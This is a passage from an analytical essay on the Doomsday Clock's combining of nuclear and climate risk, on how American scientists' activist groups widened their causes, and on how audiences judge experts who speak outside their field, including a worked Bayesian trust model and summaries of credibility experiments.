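| | Nuclear risk | Climate risk | Risk of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
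| This year | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

If the two risks are independent, the combined risk is 1 − (1 − n)(1 − c), where n is the nuclear risk and c is the climate risk. For small risks, this is almost the same as adding them. The total hasn't changed, so the hand stays where it is, which correctly answers Bronson's question of whether humanity is in more danger than before. But nuclear risk has fallen by two-fifths, perhaps because of a treaty, and climate risk has doubled. Someone who sees only the clock can't distinguish this from a year in which neither risk changed.

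With four threats, many more combinations produce the same total. A movement of the hand is also ambiguous, because any of the four could have caused it. In 2007 the hand moved two minutes for two reasons, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that movement was due to climate change.

Something like this happened in January 2017. The board moved the hand half a minute closer to midnight, mainly because of nuclear tensions and the state of politics. The clock therefore didn't show that the climate outlook had become "somewhat less dismal", as the board described it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017). The Paris climate agreement had come into force, and global emissions had been roughly flat that year.

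The Bulletin can fairly answer that it explains each threat separately in the statement published with the clock. In the introduction to the 2018 statement, *It is 2 minutes to midnight*, for instance, Bronson wrote that the nuclear situation took "center stage" that year. People who read the full statement lose very little from the use of a single number. The problem is for people who see only the headline, and they are largely the audience the clock is meant to reach.

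Merging the threats also makes it harder to compare years. The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* pointed out that the 2015 setting of three minutes was the same as in the mid-1980s, when the world had roughly 60,000 nuclear weapons. Both settings could be right under the broader definition, since climate risk could offset a lower nuclear risk. But then "the closest it has ever been" compares a total for four threats with a Cold War figure for one, and adding threats to a total can only raise it.

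### Four complaints about the clock

The complaint that applies most directly to the 2007 decision is that nuclear war and climate change happen on very different timescales. In *Is it time to call time on the Doomsday Clock* (2023), Matt Reynolds of WIRED argues that a countdown suits nuclear war, which either happens or doesn't, while the damage from warming builds up gradually and has no obvious endpoint. He notes that government policies in 2013 put the world on course for about 3.7°C of warming by 2100, and that by the time he wrote, the projection had fallen to about 2.7°C. Over the same decade, the clock moved from five minutes to 90 seconds before midnight.

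Two members of the Bulletin's board have conceded part of this. Richard Somerville agreed in 2015 that climate change "isn't quite as all-or-nothing" as nuclear war. The physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert told Reynolds that somebody starting from scratch might choose a thermometer for the climate. He also defended the clock, saying it shows the underlying state of risks that may take decades to play out, rather than the chance of a nuclear war this year. Every year of emissions commits the world to more damage, so the danger can grow even while the forecast improves. Benedict compared ranking the two threats to arguing in a burning house about whether smoke or a falling beam would be the better way to die. She answered that they are too entangled to treat separately, because nuclear power could reduce emissions but help to spread weapons, and water shortages could lead to wars.

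Pierrehumbert's defence is better than Benedict's. Benedict shows that the threats affect each other, but interacting things can still be measured separately, as a patient's blood pressure and weight are. Pierrehumbert's defence has a weakness, though, because if the clock is about decades, it makes little sense to count in seconds. Ball (2023) observed in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock* that 90 seconds hardly feels like enough time to avert anything.

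Other critics object that the time doesn't correspond to any probability. Vaughan (2018), in *How the Doomsday Clock could help trigger the armageddon it warns of*, wrote that it was "devoid of any real meaning", since an artist originally based the scale on what suited the layout. Critics most often cite the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The chemist Harrison Brown wrote in a guest editorial for the Bulletin that "Midnight is upon us", according to a Guardian report excerpted in Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe*. The clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the crisis, and the next year it moved back to 12 minutes.

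Benedict replied that the clock is not a forecast, and that too little was known during the crisis. The superpowers then set up a direct telephone line and signed a test ban, so the lasting danger had fallen. This is consistent with what Rabinowitch said the clock was for, but harder to reconcile with the board's decision in 2025 to move the hand by one second and call even that a sign of extreme danger. Publishing a separate probability for each threat would show which one had changed and let other experts say where they disagreed, though it would do little to prove the board right or wrong, because rare catastrophes provide so little evidence.

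Critics also complain that the hand seems, in the words of the Breakthrough Institute's *Risk and Time in the Anthropocene*, "perpetually stuck a few minutes before midnight". Benedict answered in 2015 that it had moved away almost as often as towards midnight. That was generous, since it had moved away eight times and towards midnight 13 times. All six moves since then have been towards midnight. Before 2007 the hand had moved towards midnight ten times and away seven times. From 2007 onwards it has moved towards midnight nine times and away once, in 2010.

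Widening the clock's scope isn't necessarily why it has tended to move towards midnight. The three moves before 2007 were also towards midnight, and nuclear arms control has deteriorated. Combining several threats wouldn't bias the clock if each were equally likely to get better or worse, but carbon dioxide builds up year after year, so the climate threat tends to grow even in a fairly good year. The hand can then move back only if some other threat improves by more than the climate worsens. An arms control treaty would be more likely to move a purely nuclear clock back, because no growing climate threat would offset it.

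The last complaint is that the clock is politically biased. Kim found that its sceptics were mostly on the right, and they have some evidence. In 2017 the board said it had moved the hand by less than a minute because Donald Trump had been president for only a few days. In its 2026 statement, the board asked Congress to "repudiate President Trump's war on renewable energy". Jerry Brown, a former Democratic governor of California, became the Bulletin's executive chair. In 2019 he, Bronson and William Perry, a former defence secretary, took the clock's message to the Democratic leaders in Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Charles Schumer.

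The Bulletin answers that survival is not a political agenda and that the physics of carbon is neither liberal nor conservative. Benedict added that the hand had moved as often under Republican presidents as under Democrats. The clock's history supports her, because six of the eight moves away from midnight came under Republicans. Five of those six came under Richard Nixon, Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, and followed arms agreements or the end of the Cold War. The Bulletin has also tried to reach conservatives with a 2019 issue on climate action from the right.

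But all six of those moves came before climate change joined the clock. A Republican president could earn a move away from midnight by signing an arms treaty, which many Republicans supported. Earning one on climate is much harder because a large part of the party opposes the policies the board wants. Even a completely fair board could therefore look partisan to many Republicans. Adding climate change probably made this problem worse but did not create it, since nuclear policy was divisive too and the Bulletin was very critical of Reagan in 1981.

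### Did widening cost the Bulletin anything?

Nobody seems to have surveyed the same audience before and after 2007 about how much it trusted the Bulletin on nuclear weapons, or to have counted press coverage before and after the change. Bronson rightly says that any movement of the hand gets considerable international attention, but that was also true when the clock was only about nuclear war.

The available readership figures start too late to show how widening the clock in 2007 affected the Bulletin's audience. Kim reports that monthly visits to the website rose from about 42,000 in 2013 to 236,000 in early 2020, but that period included a frightening confrontation with North Korea. Climate's share of the magazine also grew, from between a quarter and 30% when John Mecklin became editor to about 40%, level with nuclear subjects. The climate articles may have attracted the new readers,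 but nobody has published figures by subject. The print edition ended in 2008, a year after the widening, but many magazines were giving up print at the time. Mecklin told Kim that the Bulletin was doing well financially, but that doesn't show how its income changed after the widening.

The number of Nobel laureates on the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, one measure of its prestige, has fallen. There were 18 in 2007, 19 in 2010, 16 in 2015, 13 in 2020, nine in 2025 and eight in 2026. Deaths could account for most of the decline, since laureates tend to be old. The number also held up for several years after the Bulletin added climate change to the clock, which is some evidence against the idea that scientists left because it had lost its focus. Still, the Bulletin has either not replaced these sponsors or not been able to, so fewer laureates now vouch for its warnings, even though those warnings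 cover more dangers than before.

*A Timely Prophet* (Vuori, 2010), the main scholarly study of the clock as a symbol, treats each move as an attempt at securitization, the international relations term for persuading people to treat an issue as a threat to survival. Vuori concludes that images can help or hinder such attempts, but doubts that an image could turn something into a security issue without institutions that already treat it as one. If Vuori is right, the clock was probably never going to be as effective a warning about climate change as it had been about nuclear weapons, which already had treaties, ministries and armies devoted to them. The study interprets the clock's history and doesn't measure what audiences believed.

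Some of the better evidence comes from critics who separate the clock from the magazine. Vaughan wanted to retire the clock but called the journal "a resource of incalculable value". An article in The National Interest that proposed scrapping the clock also called the Bulletin a great publication. The magazine has continued its most technical nuclear work, including the Nuclear Notebook, a column that has counted the world's warheads in every issue since May 1987. These critics evidently still trusted the Bulletin's nuclear expertise, but they are specialists and commentators, and most people know the Bulletin only through the clock. Ball was harsher, writing in the New Statesman that only its secular message separated the Bulletin from a doomsday cult.

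Jerry Brown, who had devoted much of his retirement to climate change, is one good example of a new ally. He told Kim that he had joined the Bulletin because linking the two threats could make people more aware of both. He named reducing the nuclear threat, the Bulletin's original cause, as his first priority, and he argued to Congress for arms control as well as climate policy. He was only one recruit, though an unusually well-connected one, and he might have cared about nuclear weapons without the link to climate change.

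## How scientists' groups moved from nuclear weapons to other causes

The Bulletin combined its warnings about nuclear weapons and newer dangers in a single clock. Four other American groups that grew out of the nuclear age also took on new causes, but none of them merged its warnings into one figure. A St. Louis committee on fallout changed its name and moved on to pollution in general. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) started with a statement broad enough to cover its later causes. Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) added a second programme to its first, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) became a general science-policy body with a nuclear team.

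All four groups were separate from the professional societies their members belonged to. This separation was meant to protect scientists' credibility, and it was in place before the groups took up most of their new causes.

### Why activists formed separate groups

In the 1960s, professional societies such as the American Physical Society mostly kept to meetings and journals and stayed out of political disputes, such as whether to build a new missile. Their leaders feared that political argument would divide members and make people doubt scientists' objectivity, according to *Advice and Dissent* (1974), a study of scientists in politics by Primack and von Hippel, two physicists active in the movement.

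Kelly Moore's doctoral dissertation, *Doing good while doing science* (1993), traces the new groups to scientists whose politics clashed with the expectation that they be neutral. She argues that the clash sharpened in the 1950s and 1960s because speaking out had become less dangerous, protesters were accusing scientists of making war possible, and people on the left expected one another to bring their politics to work. A separate organization let these scientists speak publicly as scientists without speaking for colleagues who disagreed.

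Moore thinks sociologists take too narrow a view when they assume, as they often do, that experts act to protect their own authority. Many of the activists belonged to religious or political circles that valued sacrifice, and some were willing to give the public the means to challenge experts, even if their own standing suffered. If she is right, goal displacement poorly explains what these groups did in their early years, though it could still explain what they did once they had paid staff.

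Staying out of politics could also do harm. In 1966 the zoologist E. W. Pfeiffer pressed the American Association for the Advancement of Science to study the herbicides that American forces were spraying in Vietnam. Its leaders resisted for more than three years, during which the military did most of its spraying. The association eventually sent a team under the biologist Matthew Meselson, whose photographs helped to end the programme. Primack and von Hippel thought the careful work brought the association only credit. They were not neutral, since they were campaigning for more work of this kind, but the case suggests that professional societies may overestimate what they would lose by getting involved.

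### From fallout to lead paint

Scientists at Washington University and members of St. Louis religious, women's and labour groups founded the Committee for Nuclear Information in 1958. Its leaders included the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon. The committee told the public what was known about the health effects of fallout from nuclear tests and took no position on whether the tests should stop. According to Moore, it stayed neutral because opposing government policy was still risky for scientists, earlier attempts to get them to agree on a political stand had failed, and the founders believed that citizens could decide for themselves once they had the facts.

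The committee's members could still campaign outside it. The Nation's *Remembering Barry Commoner* recounts that Commoner worked with the chemist Linus Pauling on a petition against testing. The committee's neutrality therefore depended on people accepting that the same person could both inform them and petition.

The committee's best-known project collected baby teeth and measured the strontium-90 in them, a radioactive product of the tests. The St. Louis survey began in 1958, three years before Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) existed, but PSR's Pennsylvania chapter, PSR PA, credits PSR with documenting strontium-90 in children's teeth.

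In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The committee had warned about fallout rather than nuclear war, so the treaty removed much of its subject. The committee is therefore the closest of the four to a case of goal succession. By 1968 it had become the Committee for Environmental Information.

A board of 25 St. Louis citizens ran the renamed committee, while a separate Scientific Division was responsible for what its magazine, *Scientist and Citizen*, printed. In April 1968 the magazine devoted an issue to lead, a subject far from fallout. The geochemist Clair Patterson had argued that industry, especially leaded petrol, had raised the lead in Americans' bodies to many times its natural level. Most specialists in occupational poisoning dismissed his concern because they considered the average level in people's blood,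 about 0.25 parts per million, well within safe limits.

The editors began with what both sides accepted, including how much lead was in the environment and where it came from. They then set out four disputed questions. The most important was whether small amounts of lead do harm over a long period. They wrote that nobody could yet answer that question clearly, and that only the public could decide whether the risk justified the cost of reducing it. They were much firmer about slum children who ate flaking paint, because nobody disputed that danger. In the same issue, the Scientists' Institute for Public Information, a national body that had adopted the magazine, asked scientists to help communities find children with lead poisoning and improve their housing.

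This was a sensible way for a group known for its work on fallout to approach lead, because Patterson and several physicians wrote the articles, and readers did not have to believe that Commoner's colleagues were experts on it. But Patterson was largely right. The average that the specialists called normal is about seven times the level at which American health authorities now advise doctors to follow up a child's blood test. A group that presents both sides fairly is unlikely to be badly wrong, but it gets little credit for warning people.

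Neutrality did not satisfy everyone either. In 1969 the magazine became *Environment*, and in 1971 the National Science Foundation refused to support it while continuing to fund the less controversial *Science News*. The foundation later explained that it paid for science in general, not for applying science to particular social problems. By contrast, Science for the People, a group of radical scientists who disrupted scientific meetings over Vietnam, thought that merely providing information was too timid and wanted scientists to work directly for the poor.

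The committee's archived records stop in 1977, but *Environment* continued and eventually moved to another publisher. The State Historical Society of Missouri's catalogue entry, *Committee for Environmental Information Records, 1956-1977*, still describes the committee's mission entirely in terms of nuclear tests, weapons and energy, its original subject.

### A statement with room for almost anything

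Late in 1968, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) called for a strike against military research. According to EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded*, Kurt Gottfried, a visiting physicist, reworked their statement into one that senior professors might sign. Fifty did, including the heads of the biology, chemistry and physics departments. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968) opens by calling the misuse of scientific knowledge a major threat to mankind's existence. The founders also wanted to turn research away from weapons and towards environmental and social problems.

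The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) took up environmental work almost at once. In 1970 and 1971, its members lobbied Massachusetts for air quality standards and opposed an exemption for a large coal-burning power plant. They decided that the state health department was too close to industry and published an exposé of how it handled pesticides, air pollution and meat inspection. The governor eventually replaced several top health officials. UCS was therefore already working on environmental problems before people stopped worrying about nuclear war.

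UCS's emphasis tended to follow public attention, though. It opposed Richard Nixon's anti-ballistic missile system, turned to the safety of nuclear reactors, and then returned to weapons in the early 1980s with teach-ins on 150 campuses. By its twentieth anniversary in 1989, it was rallying students about global warming. Klinger reported in *UCS Marks 20 Years As Advocate For The Wise Use Of Technology* that other activists chided it for a short attention span but envied its political clout. UCS officials described it as an advocate on issues that ranked high among the public's concerns. The founders were probably sincere in setting broad aims, but those aims also made it easy for UCS to move to whatever people were worried about.

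Working on reactor safety gave the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) a chance to be visibly right, which warning of nuclear war could not. UCS lists among its achievements what it describes as a prescient call to shut down the Three Mile Island plant, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. A single success proves little for a group that criticized reactor safety in general, but an audience could at least compare the warning with an event.

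By 2009, UCS had 80,000 members, 130 staff and a budget of almost $20 million, according to Physics Today's *In profile* (2009). The budget had tripled in a decade, partly because of its attacks on how George W. Bush's administration treated science. UCS now has nearly 250 staff. A fight with an unpopular president could have brought in money for a much narrower group, so the growth doesn't show that adding causes attracted support.

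UCS was still campaigning to shrink nuclear arsenals in 2009, alongside its work on climate and farming. But EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS)* now lists climate change as the group's primary focus.

### Doctors after the Cold War

A group of physicians founded Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1961. They reasoned that medicine could do very little after a nuclear war, so doctors should help prevent one. The next year, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published their series of articles on the medical consequences of such a war.

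PSR later faded, until the issue of nuclear power revived it in 1978. According to a copy of its Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, it had 300 members before the Three Mile Island accident and 5,000 afterwards. If those figures are roughly right, fear of reactors recruited many of the doctors who later campaigned against nuclear war in the 1980s. PSR shared in the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize through International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), the federation it belongs to. PSR's growth is one of the better examples of a second danger bringing support to the campaign against the first, although the arms race of the early 1980s would surely have attracted many doctors anyway.

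PSR formally added environmental health to its mission in 1992. Many activist scientists put nuclear weapons aside in the same period, according to Arms Control Today (2021), which suggests that fading fear of nuclear war played a part. But PSR had also been interested in radiation and health for three decades, so pollution was close to its existing work. Doctors can speak about what dirty air does to the lungs at least as confidently as about what a bomb does to a city. Their training helps much less with energy policy, though it is also of little help with arms treaties.

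Some of the opposition to the work of Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) had nothing to do with its widening mission. Ian Maddocks, an Australian physician in the same movement, writes that doctors have traditionally cared more about their own reputations and loyalty to colleagues than about wider society. The profession met the movement's activism with both encouragement and hostility.

Critics on the right have focused on PSR's environmental ties. InfluenceWatch's *Physicians for Social Responsibility*, a profile from a conservative watchdog, reports that PSR received $39,500 from the Sierra Club Foundation in 2021 and that its executive director in 2024 had previously run the Iowa Environmental Council. The grant was too small to buy much influence, but the appointment suggests that PSR valued environmental experience in a leader.

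PSR has kept nuclear specialists at its national office. Its *Campaign Update* (2026) links to an article on Nevada's Cold War veterans by the manager of its programme to abolish nuclear weapons. It is less clear how much its chapters still work on nuclear weapons. The Pennsylvania chapter says it has put much of its energy into environmental health and work with schools. A national nuclear programme can therefore survive while volunteers spend their time on other causes.

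### A general institute with nuclear specialists

Manhattan Project veterans founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists (FAS) in November 1945. The group soon replaced "Atomic" with "American". Jeremy Stone, who later ran FAS for three decades, told Spencer (1995) that the new name kept the initials and let in more scientists (*Jeremy Stone (FAS), 1995*). FAS had nearly 2,500 members by 1948 and had helped to keep nuclear energy under civilian control. By 1969 its budget had fallen to about $7,000, according to the encyclopedia entry *Federation of American Scientists*.

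Stone arrived at FAS in 1970 as its only employee. He organized small committees on particular issues, and FAS took positions on supersonic airliners, reactor safety, food supplies, car pollution and the oil crisis. Its membership tripled in two years to about 6,000 in 1973.

The new subjects may not fully explain the recovery of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), because it was also regaining influence on its old one, the arms race. In a recruitment letter from the early 1970s, FAS put its opposition to the arms race first and its work on the environment second. Several former government advisers had joined after losing the argument over missile defence inside the administration. In 1971 FAS witnesses helped persuade John Stennis, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, to refuse Nixon's request for a larger missile defence system. That success probably gave FAS more credibility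 on other subjects. Stone was also an unusually energetic recruiter.

The new subjects do not seem to have caused a serious revolt among the members, but membership later fell to just over 2,000, according to the encyclopedia entry. In 2016 the Federation of American Scientists still described its purpose mainly in terms of nuclear danger. Today it says it wants to bring science, technology and talent into government to solve society's biggest problems, a goal that could cover almost any subject.

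FAS's nuclear work has nevertheless kept an excellent reputation. The Scoville Fellowship's *Federation of American Scientists* calls the Nuclear Information Project's assessments of the world's nuclear forces the "gold standard". The fellowship places young people at FAS, so it has a reason to praise it, but journalists and researchers widely use the project's figures. The same team writes the Bulletin's Nuclear Notebook. FAS probably has the widest remit of the four groups and the most respected nuclear specialists. They are likely respected because they publish warhead estimates under their own names and explain their reasoning, so other experts can check the estimates regardless of FAS's views on other subjects.

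An environmental group has also contributed to nuclear arms control. In the mid-1980s, American and Soviet scientists showed that they could monitor a Soviet halt to nuclear testing from inside the country, which revived interest in a test ban in Congress. One of the organizers, Thomas Cochran, was a nuclear physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had him on staff because it didn't limit itself strictly to the environment. He and two other physicists describe the project in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026).

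### How far separation protects credibility

Scientists tried to keep doubts about one activity from spreading to another. Stone described FAS as the action arm of the atomic scientists' movement and the Bulletin as its educational arm. FAS registered to lobby, and a senator who disliked its lobbying could still read the Bulletin. In 1970, FAS also printed a notice on its newsletter saying that the contents were not official policy unless labeled as such. The St. Louis committee's separate Scientific Division served a similar purpose inside one organization.

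PSR published a peer-reviewed journal, *The PSR Quarterly*, from 1991 to 1993. IPPNW's *M&GS/The PSR Quarterly* records that the journal then became *Medicine & Global Survival*, with a larger editorial board and the backing of the British Medical Association. Regular publication ended in 2001. Reviewers could check a paper's claims about disease, but sceptical readers were more likely to doubt PSR's choice of causes and what it wanted governments to do, which reviewers could not vouch for.

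These arrangements work best for people who know they exist. A congressional aide may understand that the Union of Concerned Scientists does not speak for the American Physical Society, but the name gives everyone else little reason to think so. Even a society that had stayed out of politics could lose some trust, as American scientists in general did among the Trump supporters in Zhang's experiment.

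Keeping programs separate inside an organization is even less effective when they all appear under one name. Early in 2026, the home page of Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) carried an item on the expiry of New START next to a campaign message that Lee Zeldin, head of the Environmental Protection Agency, "has to go". A Republican who came to read about the treaty would have seen both, with no easy way to know whether PSR's nuclear staff had anything to do with the campaign.

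According to Moore, each new group had its own view of how a responsible scientist should behave, and the groups argued about it in public. Some scientists refused all military work, others offered neutral information, and others disrupted their colleagues' meetings. She believes this variety helped to undermine the idea that scientists formed a united community whose facts could settle political questions. Forming separate groups may have spared each professional society an embarrassing vote, but it may also have weakened the authority of scientists as a whole.

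### Were the groups partisan, or was the evidence under attack?

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) often criticized John Marburger, George W. Bush's science adviser. He called many of its statements "perverse oversimplifications" and doubted that any advocacy organization could be entirely science-based. InfluenceWatch traces UCS to protests by centre-left and far-left activists at MIT, and criticizes the group's support for prosecuting oil executives over climate disinformation.

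The groups replied that politicians and companies had attacked the evidence first. Russo's *Fighting for integrity* describes a meeting in July 2004 at which scientists discussed how to resist political and corporate interference. Merrill Goozner, who directed a project on scientific integrity for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, said that researchers in many fields had recognized the same problems. On this view, anyone who defends evidence will end up criticizing whoever is in power, and will look partisan only because one party is doing more to undermine that evidence.

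The early record supports that reply fairly well. The MIT professors were angry about Vietnam and missile defence under Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat. Francis Sargent, the Massachusetts governor who replaced the health officials, was a Republican. Stennis, who listened to FAS and turned down Nixon, was a conservative Southern Democrat. In those years, the groups' criticisms crossed party lines often enough that politicians in both parties could use them.

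The more recent record is harder to judge, because the political parties now disagree much more about climate change. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its endangerment finding, the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health. Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) announced that it would sue. The lawsuit draws on doctors' expertise, since they are qualified to judge whether those gases harm health. But PSR has also demanded the removal of EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin, and in January it condemned American militarism "at home and abroad". Both positions may be reasonable, but medical evidence cannot establish either of them.

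The reply also leaves out the groups' own interests. UCS raised its profile and its income by fighting the Bush administration, which gave it a financial reason to keep fighting. Even if all its complaints were accurate, a Bush supporter had grounds to wonder about its motives. UCS would show its honesty more convincingly by making the same kind of complaints, just as loudly, against a president its donors had voted for.

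## How audiences judge experts who speak beyond their field

Linus Pauling, the chemist who worked with Barry Commoner on the petition against nuclear testing, won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his peace campaign. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat serious diseases and cure the common cold. Researchers tested these claims and found no such effects, and doctors came to regard him as a crank. He accused them of fraud. Manufacturers of vitamin C tablets paid for his vitamin C campaign.

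Pauling, a chemist, was outside his field on arms treaties as well as on vitamin C, with no special training in either. People who trusted him because of his prizes would have been right about fallout but wrong about vitamin C. Audiences face a similar difficulty in judging a warning organization that takes on new subjects.

### Why expertise travels badly

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) describes experts in one field who pass judgement in another where they lack competence. Pauling is his leading example. Ballantyne defines experts as people who have enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Trespassers may lack the evidence, the skill or both. Titles and reputation don't count as expertise, since they show social standing, which may not come with competence.

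Experts who speak beyond their field often defend themselves by saying that their skills carry over. Psychologists have studied this kind of transfer for more than a century, and Ballantyne finds the results discouraging. In one study, Brazilian children who could do sums while selling food in the street failed similar sums on paper. Transfer works better between neighbouring subjects. Samuel Wineburg asked people to explain events at the Battle of Lexington from patchy and conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, other historians came second, and high-school students came last.

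A physicist reading about the climate is probably like those other historians. The physicist knows the mathematics and so will do better than most readers, but may not know which disputes the specialists settled years ago. The Bulletin's 2007 sentence about an 80-foot rise in sea level looks like the kind of mistake this gap can cause.

Ballantyne adds that trespassers have trouble noticing their own errors because they lack the knowledge needed to spot them. An organization's confidence that it is ready to take on a new subject is therefore weak evidence that it is ready.

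### Questions that belong to several fields

Some questions can be answered only by combining several fields. Explaining the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for example, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions and suspects that most important questions are like this, so experts who never left their own fields could not answer them. He mentions nuclear arms control as a problem that requires several disciplines.

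If Ballantyne is right, the atomic scientists were trespassing from the beginning. They knew better than anyone what a bomb would do to a city, but their knowledge of physics didn't show them how likely governments were to use one. The first warning from the doctors in Physicians for Social Responsibility was easier to defend because it was conditional. They said that if a nuclear war happened, medicine could do very little afterwards. Ballantyne accepts conditional claims like this as part of an expert's own field, and a doctor can make this one without estimating the chance of war.

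Experts who want to speak beyond their field can learn the second field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists announced that free will was an illusion. They can also work with people who already know it. Ballantyne calls this an "easement", after the legal right to cross somebody else's land. Organizations can do this more easily than individuals. Pauling could not easily have become a medical researcher, but the Bulletin could put climate scientists on its board, and the St. Louis committee could ask a geochemist and several physicians to write about lead. An organization with the right specialists may not be trespassing, however far the new subject is from the old one.

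An organization that brings in specialists from another field still has to choose them well, and Ballantyne leaves open how an outsider can tell whether a collaborator represents a field fairly. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognize. But they argue that trespassers must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking specialists' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously. A nuclear group that hired one brilliant dissident climatologist would gain some expertise but still fail this test.

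These arguments are about whether an audience should believe an organization that has moved into a new field. Most people will never find out who wrote its climate report. They see a familiar organization warning about something new, and some wonder why it is doing so.

### What a new warning reveals about motives

A simple model with invented numbers shows how that suspicion could damage the original warning. Suppose a listener thinks there are two kinds of warning organization: evidence-led ones, which warn when the evidence supports it, and cause-led ones, which warn when doing so helps a political cause. The listener is 80% sure that a particular organization is evidence-led.

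The body now issues a warning about a new harm. The listener doubts that this harm is serious, and thinks an evidence-led body would issue such a warning with a probability of only 0.3, compared with 0.9 for a cause-led one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the listener's new level of trust:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.42 ≈ 57%

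A second listener also starts at 80% trust but thinks the new harm is obvious, and expects either kind of organization to warn about it with probability 0.9. The warning is therefore not evidence about the organization's motives, and trust stays at 80%. Both listeners have reasoned correctly, but they at first disagreed only about the new harm and now disagree about the organization too.

The first listener's loss of trust also affects the original threat. Say the listener would give that threat a 20% chance of being real before hearing any warning. An evidence-led body would warn of it with a probability of 0.9 if it is real and 0.1 if it isn't. A cause-led body would warn with a probability of 0.9 either way. At 80% trust, the chance of hearing a warning about an unreal threat is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. The listener's belief after the warning is then:

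(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.26) ≈ 46%

When trust drops to 57%, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 0.44, and belief after the warning drops to 34%.

| Situation | Trust that the body is evidence-led | Belief in the original threat after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trust | 100% | 69% |
| Before any new warning | 80% | 46% |
| After one suspicious new warning | 57% | 34% |
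| After a second one | 31% | 26% |
| No trust | 0% | 20% |

The original warning used to raise the listener's belief by 26 percentage points and now raises it by 14, even though the listener has learned nothing new about the original threat. The result is the same if the listener hears about the new harm first.

The fourth row may overstate the loss of trust, because it assumes that a second new warning looks as suspicious as the first. Listeners would lose less trust the second time if they think that honest experts who worry about one of the new harms usually worry about the other.

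Trust can also rise if the listener suspects the body of favouring one party and the new warning embarrasses that party, because an evidence-led body is more likely than a cause-led one to issue such a warning. With the two probabilities swapped, to 0.9 for an evidence-led body and 0.3 for a cause-led one, trust rises from 80% to 92%.

The model covers only motives, not perceived competence or the penalty that audiences may impose on organizations they can't easily classify. A listener could think an organization sincere about every subject but ignorant about half of them. The model also assumes that an organization has the same motives on every subject. Someone who thinks the doctors are guided by evidence on bombs but by a cause on pollution would still believe them about bombs.

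### Advocating a policy

Experiments on experts' credibility often mix up three activities: recommending a policy, taking a party's side and speaking on a new subject. Only speaking on a new subject counts as widening, though an organization that widens its remit often does the other two as well.

Recommending a policy seems to do surprisingly little harm to an expert's credibility. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed American adults a short biography of an invented expert, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports a sample of 1,235. The biography presented Wilson as either a climate scientist or a television weather forecaster. The post publicized an interview in which, depending on the version, he discussed new evidence, called for action in general or backed a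 specific policy.

One of the researchers described the results in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Wilson was as credible when he called for action on climate change, including cuts to emissions from coal-fired power stations, as when he only described the evidence. His credibility fell only when he called for building more nuclear power stations.

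If people had been penalizing Wilson for leaving his field, the recommendation about coal should have hurt him too, since knowing about the climate doesn't make anyone an expert on power stations of either kind. They seem to have disliked the other proposal itself more than his speaking outside his field. The test was also mild, because participants read that Wilson had given an interview but did not read it, and they rated all his posts as more scientific than political. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but cautioned that scientists should not take them as permission to say anything they liked, according to the publisher's announcement, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

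The effect of a recommendation also depends on the subject. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) surveyed 2,453 Americans about a scientist who discussed flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather. The scientist either gave only information or added a controversial or uncontroversial recommendation. In the corrected figures (Beall, Myers and colleagues, *Correction*, 2019), a controversial recommendation lowered credibility when the subject was flu (coefficient −0.38), raised it when the subject was severe weather (0.26), and made no clear difference for marijuana or climate change. The recommendation affected credibility partly by changing what people thought of the scientist's motives, especially whether the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it. This fits the model's emphasis on motives but doesn't test its arithmetic.

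Advocacy can even slightly raise an expert's credibility. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch people an article by an invented professor of ecology and climate on why gardens should have plants instead of paving. In one version he stuck to the facts, while in the other he told readers to remove their paving and said that he had removed his own. The advocate scored higher for credibility, but by no more than about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. He gained most on sensitivity, and his ratings for expertise, competence and trustworthiness showed no clear change. People who worried about climate change tended to rate the advocate above the neutral author, while the least worried tended to do the opposite, but this difference was small.

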